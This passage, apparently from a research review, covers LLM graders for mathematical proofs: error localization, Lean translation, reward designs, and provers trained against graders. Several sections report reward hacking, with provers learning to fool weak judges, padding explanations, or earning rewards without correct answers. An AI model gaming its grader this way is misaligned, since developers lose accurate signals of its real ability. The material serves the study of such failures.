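Wang and colleagues built two datasets, both with proofs by GPT-4o and labels by doctoral students in mathematics. ProofLoc-Olympiad has 350 problems in algebra and number theory, and ProofLoc-University has 200 from textbooks on subjects such as topology and real analysis. With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve raised exact first-error accuracy from 72.3% to 81.4% on the olympiad problems and from 75.0% to 84.5% on the university problems. Separating the valid proofs from the flawed ones shows where the gains came from:

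| Problems and method | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, direct reading | 8 of 197 | 33 of 153 | 133 of 197 |
| Olympiad, FaithSieve | 8 of 197 | 14 of 153 | 146 of 197 |
| University, direct reading | 4 of 70 | 22 of 130 | 42 of 70 |
| University, FaithSieve | 6 of 70 | 9 of 130 | 48 of 70 |

Of FaithSieve's 51 additional correct answers, 32 came from accepting valid proofs that the direct reader had rejected, and 19 came from naming the right step more often in flawed proofs. False acceptance didn't fall on either dataset. Direct reading already caught about 95% of the flawed proofs, so there was little room to reduce false acceptance. The proofs came from a much older model than the grader, and a stronger prover's mistakes might be harder to notice.

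A formal proof can show that a suspicious-looking step is valid, which may be how FaithSieve avoids so many false rejections. The ablations on the olympiad problems fit this explanation for GPT-5.4, but less well for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows exact first-error accuracy.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Tree of proof states only | 75.7% | 65.7% |
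| Small inferences, reviewed without Lean | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| With Lean, filter for faithful translation loosened or off | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| With Lean, but on the original coarse steps | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |

Breaking the proof into small inferences gave the small model most of its gain, even without Lean. GPT-5.4 gained little from this alone. It also needed Lean evidence, but using that evidence without a strict filter was worse than using none. The ablations reused stored results from the full system where possible, so they show the effect of removing a component from this pipeline and don't measure how well a simpler system designed from scratch could do.

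FaithSieve used 137 times as many tokens as direct reading, about 125,000 per problem compared with 900. The direct reader was also unusually restricted. Its prompt allowed only "correct" or a step number as an answer, and the university experiment capped its output at 64 tokens. This left it almost no room to work through the proof, although longer reasoning had greatly improved other graders.

Wang and colleagues tried some larger baselines. On the university problems, a vote among five direct readings and a panel of two critics with an adjudicator each scored 76.0%. They matched the full token budget only with Qwen3.5-9B, on 200 of the puzzle solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake. In that test, FaithSieve scored 61.0%, the best method without Lean scored 55.5%, and a vote among 241 direct readings scored 51.0%. The model's extended reasoning was switched off in all of these runs. Repeating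 short answers is evidently a poor use of the budget, but the experiments don't show how well GPT-5.4 could grade the same proofs with one long, careful reading.

The method also depends on what Lean can express easily. The olympiad set has no geometry or combinatorics, where translation often requires choosing how to represent a diagram or a counting argument.

### When the rewrite hides the error

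Rewriting a proof can make a valid step look false, which leads to false rejection. It can also repair a bad step, and then the grader may accept a flawed proof because it has checked a better one. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translation into formal language, covers both mistakes. It calls turning a valid step into a false one "error induction", and it requires a faithful translation of an invalid step to keep the error. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), on formalizing the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*, applies the same standard to gaps. A faithful version must show where the gaps are and not let an automatic prover fill them.

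Rewriting a proof defeats the purpose of checking it if the rewrite silently repairs errors. Guo and colleagues, who built the student tool LeanSide, warn that silent repairs would make it harder for students to see whether the system had correctly interpreted and verified their own reasoning. A model being trained to write proofs would be rewarded for an argument it didn't write.

A rewriter might repair the earlier faulty step from $a^2 = b^2$ to $a = b$ by turning it into a lemma that assumes $a$ and $b$ are positive. The lemma is true and its proof is valid, so checking that module alone finds no error. The error is now where the proof uses the lemma without having shown that $a$ and $b$ are positive. The block checker of Barkallah and colleagues has to verify such premises, so it could still catch the mistake there. If the rewriter had also added positivity to the theorem's assumptions,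 only a comparison with the original would reveal the mistake.

Sun's grader keeps the original sentence word for word beside its expansion, and its prompt forbids it to verify a step by substituting a different argument. But the line between expanding an argument and replacing it is hard to draw. In one run that accepted a valid proof, the grader traced most of the open steps to two missing links in topology. It closed one by replacing an indirect justification with a more precise published theorem, and the other by building a short argument of its own. If a flawed proof had the same kind of gap, such a grader might fill it and credit the prover.

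The safeguards of Barkallah and colleagues are better at catching distortions in the rewrite than errors the rewrite has repaired. A distortion produces an objection that the calibrator can compare with the original, but a repaired error produces none. In the competition experiments, the calibrator could still catch a repaired error because it graded the original steps again. For First Proof, its instructions were narrower. It could dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage of the original that supplied what was supposedly missing, and it could not add errors in modules that had passed. These rules stop the calibrator from dismissing a real error, but if the rewriter has repaired a module, only the earlier comparison of the rewrite with the original can catch the repair.

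Human experts examined 50 proofs that Wang and colleagues had divided into smaller steps, and found that the rewriting preserved the first error in 43. The other seven may not all have been wrongly accepted, because a rewrite can move an error to a different step without removing it. This would fit FaithSieve's results, since it accepted only 4% of the flawed olympiad proofs but named the wrong step in another 22%.

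Experts also examined 135 translations into Lean and judged 20 of them unfaithful. The filter had accepted 13 of those 20. Some had gained an extra assumption, some made a weaker claim than the original, and some were trivially true. Of the translations the filter accepted, 89% were faithful, compared with 85% of all 135. Such a small improvement is hard to reconcile with the ablation, in which loosening the filter lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than ten points. The audited translations may not be typical of those that decide a verdict, and 20 unfaithful ones are a small sample.

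Barkallah and colleagues suggest training provers to write pseudo-formal proofs themselves. The grader would then check the prover's own words, with no translation step to run or to introduce errors. But the prover would also decide what goes into each module. As they point out, the format allows an entire difficult proof to go into a single module, so a grader would also have to enforce length limits.

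## Experiments that train graders to find the right error

The graders in the previous two sections are mostly general-purpose models, and only their instructions and input change. Developers can also train the grader, using reinforcement learning on proofs that already have labels. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes the simplest way to reward it. The grader writes a long analysis and a verdict, and its reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. A grader that rejects the argument from $a^2 = b^2$ to $a = b$ because "step 1 is false", even though step 1 is given in the problem, gets the same reward as one that gives the counterexample $a = 1$, $b = -1$.

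Graders often reject flawed proofs for the wrong reasons even without such training. *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 model-written proofs with expert analyses. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed ones, but its score fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts' analysis. The eleven models tested dropped by an average of 12.3 points.

### A second grader that checks the reasons

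Shao and colleagues first trained their grader on verdicts. Experts scored proofs of competition problems 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader had to list the issues it found and predict the score. Its reward was $R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}$. The first factor is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The second is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ the grader's. If a proof has a fatal flaw ($s = 0$), a grader that predicts 0 gets the full reward even if it invented every issue on its list.

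To prevent this, they trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the first grader's analyses. It checks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 0 if none of the reported issues is real and 0.5 if only some are. The new reward is

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so the grader with the invented list now gets nothing.

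On held-out proofs, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were only as accurate as before, and there is no sign that it accepted fewer flawed proofs. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, so part of the increase may reflect what this particular model rates highly.

The meta-verifier's instructions may explain why the scores didn't improve. Under them, it must approve any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. $R_{\text{meta}}$ therefore penalizes only invented errors, and only $R_{\text{score}}$ penalizes missed ones. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5. A grader that misses the error and awards 1 gets $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, but one that awards the correct 0.5 because of an invented error gets $1 \times 0 = 0$. The grader also doesn't have to find the first error, since any real issue that supports the score is enough.

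In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. It generated several analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier review their objections. If the meta-verifier upheld none of them, the procedure labeled the proof 1. A flawed proof would thus enter the training data as valid if every analysis missed the flaw. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

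### Rewards for naming the right step

A reward can also depend on where the grader places the error. The grader of Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, comments on each step, gives a verdict and quotes the first wrong step. Apart from 0.1 for following the format, its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if it accepts a valid solution} \\ 0.6 + \text{F1} & \text{if it rejects a flawed one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

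Here F1 measures the overlap between the quoted step and the labelled one, from 0 to 1. If the labelled error is "So $a = b$", a grader that quotes exactly this step gets 1.6. A grader that rejects the solution but quotes a step with no overlap gets 0.6.

Tian and colleagues chose these values because they expected a plain reward of 1 or 0 to push the grader towards answering "correct". That answer earns the full reward on a valid solution, but on a flawed one the grader must also find the right step. Suppose a solution has a 60% chance of being flawed, as far as the grader can tell, and the grader would name the right step in 40% of flawed solutions. Under the plain reward, accepting the solution earns 0.4 on average and rejecting it earns $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the grader does better by accepting even though the solution is probably flawed.

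With the graded reward, accepting earns $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ and rejecting earns $0.6 \times (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60$, if a wrong step has no overlap with the right one. The bias now favors rejecting over accepting, because rejecting earns more whenever the chance of a flaw is above 44%.

The results fit this calculation. Tian and colleagues trained on solutions to competition exercises and tested on 1,890 other solutions, half of which had a wrong final answer. The table gives Qwen2-7B's average error rates and its balanced F1 for finding the first error on ProcessBench.

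| Training | Flawed solutions accepted | Valid solutions rejected | F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 18% | 26.6% |
| Imitating critiques by GPT-4o | 29% | 33% | 24.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the graded reward | 8% | 43% | 38.0% |
| The same, adjusted for perplexity | 12% | 29% | 42.2% |

The last row includes the paper's main proposal, which adjusts training to counter the models' tendency to accept solutions with low perplexity, such as their own. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. Before training, Qwen2-7B accepted 72% of its own flawed solutions but only 33% of those by Mistral-7B. The adjusted training gives more weight to critiques that go against this tendency, for example by rejecting a low-perplexity solution. It also weights valid and flawed solutions equally.

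False acceptance fell sharply and false rejection rose by less, so the grader became better at telling good solutions from bad. But none of the experiments removes the bonus for the right step, so they don't show how much it contributed. Imitating GPT-4o reduced false acceptance without improving localization. All the flawed test solutions also had wrong final answers, which a grader can detect by solving the problem. Tian and colleagues also chose the version of each trained model that did best on these same tests, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

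### Critiques that stop at the first error

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, thought that graders miss errors because they repeat a step instead of testing it. They began by having Qwen2.5-72B write example critiques of 4,500 solutions from PRM800K. For each step up to the first error, the model wrote one critique, then a second that either checked the step in a different way or looked for mistakes in the first critique, and then merged the two. Yang and colleagues kept a solution only if the second critique's judgment of every step matched the human label. Of the 4,100 wrong steps in the resulting data, the second critique caught 565 that the first had passed.

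Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate these critiques. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of 1 for the right step number or for correctly reporting no error, and 0 otherwise. The table gives its results on the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest.

| Problems | First error located: before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Valid solutions accepted: before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
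|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 44% | 61% | 82% | 93% | 94% |
| MATH | 23% | 47% | 64% | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| OlympiadBench | 15% | 33% | 52% | 86% | 77% | 73% |
| Omni-MATH | 15% | 30% | 48% | 81% | 75% | 71% |

Localization improved on every set, but the trained grader rejected more valid solutions on the two harder ones. Like other first-error scores, these figures don't give the false acceptance rate.

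The reward is the plain kind that Tian and colleagues warn against, yet the grader did not drift towards answering "correct" on hard problems. The bias towards "correct" weakens as localization improves. A grader that names the right step in 90% of flawed solutions earns more reward on average by rejecting a solution once the chance of a flaw is above 53%. For a grader that names the right step in 40% of them, the threshold is 71%.

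A grader can identify the right step but give a wrong reason, as in an example that Yang and colleagues use to illustrate their grader's strengths. A solution looks for four consecutive even integers, starting with $x$, whose sum $4x + 12$ is a square $y^2$. Step 2 concludes that $y - 2$ and $y + 2$ are both divisible by 4. The untrained model repeats the step and approves it. The trained grader writes $y = 2k$, finds $x = k^2 - 3$, and rejects the claim because it concludes that $y$ only has to be even. This reason is wrong because $x$ is even, so $k$ must be odd, which makes both $y - 2$ and $y + 2$ divisible by 4.

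But the claim is true. Since $x$ is even, $k$ must be odd, so $y - 2 = 2(k-1)$ and $y + 2 = 2(k+1)$ are both multiples of 4. The solution omits this argument, so a strict marker could call the step unjustified. The grader raised a different, mistaken objection, but a reward based on the step number would be the same for either objection.

### Step labels from Lean

PRM800K covers exercises with a final answer. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets step labels for proofs without human annotators. Claude models wrote each step of a proof twice, in prose and in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean code worked, and Lean then checked the code. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. A second model call filters out failures caused by coding errors rather than mathematical ones. The dataset has 10,634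 proofs with about 152,000 step labels. The trained grader reads only the prose.

The reward combines the labels with the verdict. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the grader marks correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. For a flawed proof, the reward is

$$r = 0.7 \, R_c R_i + 0.3 \, V$$

where $V$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a valid proof, the grader gets the 0.7 only if it marks every step correct. One proof in the data has six steps, of which the fifth asserts something without justification, so steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. Possible answers earn the following rewards:

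| Steps marked incorrect | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because of the product, a grader can't get much reward by giving every step the same label. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which uses the same formula to find mistakes in the records of AI agents, explains the verdict term. Without it, a grader that catches no wrong step gets 0, and if every sampled answer gets 0, the group provides no training signal. The formula also gives 0.825 to a grader that wrongly objects to step 4, so a near miss gets most of the reward even if the grader missed the actual error.

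Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on these proofs and, for comparison, on PRM800K, with the same reward and the same number of updates. The grader trained on the Lean-labelled proofs did better on proof benchmarks, with a balanced accuracy of 72.8% against 63.1% on Hard2Verify and 66.4% against 57.0% on IMO-GradingBench. The grader trained on PRM800K did better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, with a balanced F1 of 83.0% against 74.9%. Training the same model to solve problems instead of grading them did not improve its results on any of these benchmarks.

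The IMO-GradingBench scores do imply that the grader trained on Lean labels accepted fewer flawed proofs than the one trained on PRM800K. The PRM800K grader accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were fully correct. Given its balanced accuracy, it must have accepted about 75% of the flawed ones. For the Lean grader, the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to 67%, so its false acceptance rate can't be higher than that. Both graders had the same reward, so the difference comes from the training data. It could be due to the labels or simply to training on proofs.

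The labels contain many errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine samples of steps labeled wrong, without showing it the labels. It judged 13 of 30 steps correct and justified in each of the two most common classes they kept. Claude may have missed some real errors, but most of these steps were probably valid, and their Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. Training on these labels rewards a grader for objecting to good steps.

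### Steps that can still lead to the right answer

Process reward models usually score steps without explaining the scores. Many learn from the automatic labels mentioned earlier, which depend on whether a step can still lead to the right final answer. A language model continues the solution from the step several times, and software compares the final answers with the known one. Hard estimation counts the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, while soft estimation uses the share that do. Neither method works for a theorem that has no final answer to compare.

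An invalid step is labeled correct if a later step repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A solution correctly finds $10101 = 3 \times 7 \times 481$, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since $481 = 13 \times 37$, the correct answer is 40. A continuation from the false claim may still factor 481 correctly and reach 40, in which case the claim is labeled correct. A process reward model trained on such labels gave this step 88.9 points out of 100.

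With hard estimation, the problem gets worse as the number of continuations grows. If each continuation has a 20% chance of repairing an invalid step, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight succeeds. The opposite error is also common on hard problems. If a continuation from a valid step succeeds only 10% of the time, all eight fail in 43% of cases, and the valid step gets the label "incorrect".

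Xie and colleagues tried to clean the labels in two stages. In the first, a language model checks whether each successful continuation succeeded by revising the step being labeled. If so, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. In the second, they train a process reward model on the corrected labels, replace any label that differs strongly from the model's score with that score, and train again. They repeat this, allowing a smaller difference each time. The table gives the results on ProcessBench for a model with 7 billion parameters.

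| Training labels | Average balanced F1 | Omni-MATH: first error located | Omni-MATH: valid solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard estimation, eight continuations | 30.4% | 12.9% | 54.6% |
| After the first stage | 44.3% | 20.8% | 55.7% |
| After both stages | 57.4% | 32.9% | 61.9% |

The model located more errors without rejecting more valid solutions, and its score for "481 is prime" fell to 35.8. But on Omni-MATH it still failed to identify the right step in two thirds of the flawed solutions. The cleaned labels also still contained many errors. For the combination of models that produced the training data, the first stage raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. The second stage assumes that when the model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. If the model has learned to accept some kind of invalid step, this stage can turn correct labels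 into wrong ones.

A grader that writes critiques can also learn from such labels. In a second version of their experiment, Yang and colleagues used continuations to label 14,200 solutions and discarded those with unclear results. Their grader reached an average F1 of about 62% on the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with about 66% when trained on 40,700 solutions with human labels.

### Whether false acceptance falls too

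Only *AdvancedMathBench* compares a reward for the verdict alone with a reward that also depends on the reasons, using the same starting model. For the second reward, gpt-oss-120b compares the grader's output with an expert's analysis of the same proof and rates the verdict, the errors found and the explanation. The table gives the error rates on 94 held-out university-level proofs. From the third row on, each row adds one change to the row above.

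| Training | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| More expert-labelled hard proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| Repaired proofs as examples of valid ones | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Eight readings, all of which must accept | 15.0% | 20.6% |

Rewarding the reasons lowered false acceptance by 4.8 points without raising false rejection, so the grader didn't simply become stricter. But that drop corresponds to fewer than five proofs, and the training data may include other proofs of the same problems. The rating also covers the whole explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding the step number alone would have had the same effect.

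Shao and colleagues also rewarded their grader for giving good reasons, but its scores became no more accurate. This may be because their meta-verifier approves an analysis that overlooks an error, whereas gpt-oss-120b has the expert's list of errors and can lower the rating for each one the grader missed.

The choice of training proofs made a larger difference than rewarding the grader for its reasons. Most of the hard proofs were flawed, and adding them made the grader reject more proofs, both valid and flawed. Adding about 1,200 valid proofs, which models had produced by repairing flawed ones, cut false rejection by more than half and raised false acceptance by less than three points.

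## What happens when provers are trained or selected against a grader

A prover in training adapts to its grader. To test whether step-level grading withstands this better, one could train two copies of the same prover, one against a grader that gives a holistic verdict and one against a grader that must locate the first error, and then have experts check the resulting proofs. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence so far is indirect.

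### The closest comparison

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, came closest, but with problems that have a final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against a grader that judges every step and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the solution. In the simplest version, the reward is the verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0. In another, the share of steps marked correct also counts:

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

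Here the grader has marked $k$ of the $n$ steps correct. A prover can raise this reward without doing better mathematics. A rejected solution with four correct steps and one wrong one earns 0.32, but if the prover splits each correct step in two, eight of the nine steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.36. Rahman and colleagues found that provers exploited rewards based on step counts by splitting or merging steps.

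A method in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) has the same weakness, because its reward for a wrong solution depends on the share of steps before the first error. The method uses a language model only to locate the error, since the answer key has already shown that the solution is wrong. A proof grader also has to decide whether there is an error.

The verdict alone worked well as a reward for Rahman and colleagues. The table gives the prover's average accuracy on six benchmarks, measured against the known answers:

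| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example solutions only | 34.5% |
| Reward for matching the known answer | 43.9% |
| Verdict of a grader that labels each step | 44.1% |
| Verdict of a grader that also explains each label | 47.4% |

The grader that explained its labels provided the better reward, even though it was slightly worse at finding first errors on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 65.7% against 67.5%. Some of its advantage as a reward may be chance, since the advantage on each of the two smallest benchmarks is one problem out of 30.

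Rahman and colleagues also built a grader that gives a verdict without labelling any steps, but they used only their other two graders in the reinforcement learning runs. A run with this grader would have provided the missing comparison, at least for problems with a final answer.

### Training on proofs

In an October 2026 study, Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B to write proofs, using a judge that checks them step by step. The prover works on textbook exercises and can look up definitions and theorems in a copy of the textbook with the solutions removed. The judge, GLM-5.2, has a reference solution and must return the index of the first error.

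The judge's instructions are meant to block several shortcuts. A cited theorem counts only if the proof gives enough detail for the judge to check that it applies. A vague appeal to authority, such as "it is known", doesn't justify a step. The judge must also ignore any grading instructions in the proof.

Training raised accuracy on 626 test problems from 51.5% to 79.5%. But the judge that gave the rewards also scored the test proofs, and the study reports no expert check of them. Some or all of the increase could therefore come from flawed proofs that the judge accepts, as in the model of Moya and colleagues.

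Two other results suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. When Kong and colleagues removed the textbook section an exercise came from and the neighbouring sections, the trained prover's accuracy fell to 74.6%, compared with 79.8% when they removed the same number of other sections. If the prover had only learned to satisfy the judge, removing the relevant section would have made little difference. The trained model also improved by about two points on each of two benchmarks that are unrelated to proofs and use different judges. Neither result shows how much of the 28-point increase reflects valid proofs.

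The study's ablations vary the rewards for using the textbook. When only accepted proofs earned a reward, accuracy reached 74.9%. The remaining gain came from a bonus for consulting the book and from feedback on which lookups were useful. The judge was the same in every version, so the study doesn't show what the first-error index or the rule on vague authority contributed.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a reward that doesn't depend on localization. QED-Nano is a prover with 4 billion parameters that first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then went through reinforcement learning on olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each training problem. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn no points and cases that call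 for a deduction. A small model, GPT-OSS-20B, grades each proof using the scheme, and the total is the reward.

Under this scheme, a proof that establishes everything except periodicity gets 5 points, while Kong and colleagues' judge would give it −1, the same as a worthless proof. Partial credit lets a prover learn from a problem it can't yet solve. But under GRPO, if one proof out of eight gets 5 points and the rest get 0, the 5-point proof has an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a complete proof would get in its place.

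QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, which is far better than other models of its size. A prover can evidently improve a lot without step-level rewards. Qu and colleagues didn't train a version with step-level rewards, so it is unclear whether these would have helped. Comparing the two provers doesn't answer this either, because they differ in size, problems, grader and much else. Shao and colleagues used another design, in which the prover is also rewarded for assessing its own proof accurately.

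The accuracy of the grader can matter as much as the format of the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders that applied marking schemes to answers to medical questions. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgments and the stronger one on 92%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained against the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained against the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

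### How training exploits a weak judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied a much simpler kind of judge. It receives a grade-school word problem and a solution, and classifies the final answer as correct or incorrect without reasoning first and without access to the correct answer. Wang trained two small models against such judges, with thresholds set so that the judges initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

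Training quickly made the judges less reliable. For the smaller prover, a judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% later. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 16% to 47%. The provers' accuracy on new problems didn't measurably improve, and with the weaker judges it fell. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger prover's accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge had kept that prover from improving.

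Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. One correctly finds that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A grader that checked each step would have a good chance of catching this error, but the experiment didn't include one.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were also harder to fool in the long run. It is less clear what determines how quickly a prover learns to fool a judge. Wang picked two pairs of runs in advance to examine the hypothesis that this takes longer when the judge is much more capable than the prover. In both pairs, the prover fooled the judge sooner when the judge had the larger advantage. But the twelve combinations of prover and judge were too few to separate the effect of this advantage from that of the judge's accuracy.

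Even the 7-billion-parameter judge's false acceptance rate nearly tripled, so a rate measured on fixed solutions poorly predicts the rate during training. Proof graders that reason at length may be harder to exploit, but checking steps does not by itself prevent exploitation. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that provers could earn near-perfect rewards from process reward models while getting almost no answers right, in one case by writing so little of substance that there was hardly anything to mark wrong.

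### An experiment with an exact reward

It takes a lot of work to find out whether a rising reward reflects better proofs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which software can score every explanation exactly. A model has to explain the decisions of access policies, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. It does this by naming the features it considers relevant. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so software can work out which features were responsible for any decision. The model's true score is the harmonic mean of the share of named features that matter and the share of features needed for the decision that it named.

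A simpler check tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. It can't detect padding, since a list of all ten features always passes. In one case the model named eight features when only three mattered. The simpler check would give that list full marks, but the true score would be about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters against this check for 150 steps. On new policies, the check's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the model named more features than before. Training against the exact reward raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the simpler check always led to worse explanations than the exact reward, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs.

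In one run, a language model served as judge, and the true score ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. But this judge, a version of Claude Haiku, only had to recognize which features the explanation named, and software did the rest of the scoring. Deciding whether a proof step follows from the previous ones is much harder, so the result is weak evidence that language models can safely grade proofs.

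The experiment is more informative about how a reward treats padding. A prover can raise its share of correct steps by adding trivial steps that are certain to be correct, so a reward for that share has a similar weakness to the simpler check. Under the all-steps rule, padding only adds chances for a false alarm, so the prover has a reason to use fewer, longer steps. Longer steps are probably harder to check, so the developer may need to limit their length if the prover decides where steps begin and end.

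Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations. The check that ignored padding preferred the worse one 21% of the time, and the language model did so 9% of the time on a similar test. They also recorded whether each check tended to score explanations too high or too low. When the same amount of ranking error reached the model in training, checks that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as checks that scored too low. The further runs confirmed the direction of this difference but not its size. Scoring too low can also be harmful. With random errors in 15% of the judgments about which features the explanation named, the check's scores were too low on average, and the true score fell to 0.678.

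Developers could test a proof grader in the same way, by giving it pairs of valid and flawed proofs of the same theorem. The flawed proofs would need to include features a prover might learn to produce, such as padding or merged steps. Such a test can only find weaknesses that its designers thought of, and a prover in training may find others.

### Selecting proofs without training

A flawed proof can get past a grader even if nobody trains the prover against it, because the prover can keep revising until the grader accepts. Huang and Yang's pipeline works this way, with a step-by-step grader that must accept the proof five times in a row. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the creators of IMO-ProofBench ran this pipeline on the benchmark's 30 advanced problems. The grader accepted solutions to 28 of them, but most of those solutions were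 completely wrong.

Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for cases where the revisions settle on a flawed proof that the grader rates as essentially correct. In their run, the pipeline accepted solutions to only 15 problems, and an automatic grader with reference solutions marked just one of those solutions wrong. That grader also misses errors, so the true number of wrong solutions may be higher.

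The wrong solution proves two partial results and says that the last part of the argument is missing. In 20 further checks, the pipeline's grader accepted it six times. Five acceptances in a row would be rare at that rate, but the pipeline goes through many drafts. After Dang and colleagues deleted the admission that the argument was incomplete, the grader rejected the solution all 20 times. They conclude that the grader, once told that the solution was incomplete, checked only whether the partial results were true. Step-by-step checking alone can't prevent this, because every step in such a solution can be valid.

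Dang and colleagues suspect that the grader's feedback contributes to the problem. The prover changes whatever the grader flagged until the proof passes. Telling the prover where the error is allows targeted repairs, but it can also help the prover hide the error.

Their own pipeline tests the claims that a proof depends on separately from the proof:

1. A model picks out up to three statements that an unfinished or doubtful proof needs, and writes each one as a self-contained problem, together with its negation.
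2. New calls try to prove the statement and its negation without seeing the original proof.
3. If the grader accepts a proof of only one of the two, later attempts can use the result. If it accepts both, at least one acceptance must be false, and the pipeline treats the statement as unresolved.

For example, a proof might depend on the claim that $a^2 = b^2$ always implies $a = b$. The pair $a = 1$, $b = -1$ proves the negation, which shows that later attempts need a different approach. Barkallah and colleagues got their worst results with isolated steps, but here each statement has to include the conditions it needs.

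With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this pipeline scored 55% on the 30 advanced problems. Without the separate statements, it scored 34.3%, even with a budget of about 2.1 million tokens per problem, which is as many as the full pipeline needed for the hardest one. The difference is evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much the checking improved, because the procedure also gives the prover new lemmas to work with.

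Dang and colleagues also tested whether seeing the original proof attempts interferes with judgment. Of 73 extracted statements, the system settled 30 when it saw them alone and 25 when it also saw the original problem and two earlier attempts. Dang and colleagues emphasize that 20 of the 30 were no longer settled once the attempts were included, but 15 of the 25 were statements the system had not settled when it saw them alone. Chance could easily explain the difference between 20 changes in one direction and 15 in the other. The prompts with earlier attempts were also longer, which might itself have affected the results.

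The pipeline's grader is deliberately strict. Dang and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on 1,000 solutions with human marks, counting 6 or 7 points as valid:

| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 17.2% | 26.1% |
| Strict grader that also sees three earlier attempts | 26.9% | 8.8% |
| Automatic grader with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% |

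The strict grader had the highest combined error rate, but it worked better in the pipeline than the version that saw earlier attempts. When a pipeline searches for a single proof, a false acceptance can end the search with a wrong answer, while a false rejection usually leads to another round. False rejections do more harm in training, so a grader that is strict enough for selecting proofs may be too strict for training a prover.

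## Proofs whose flaw lies in no single step

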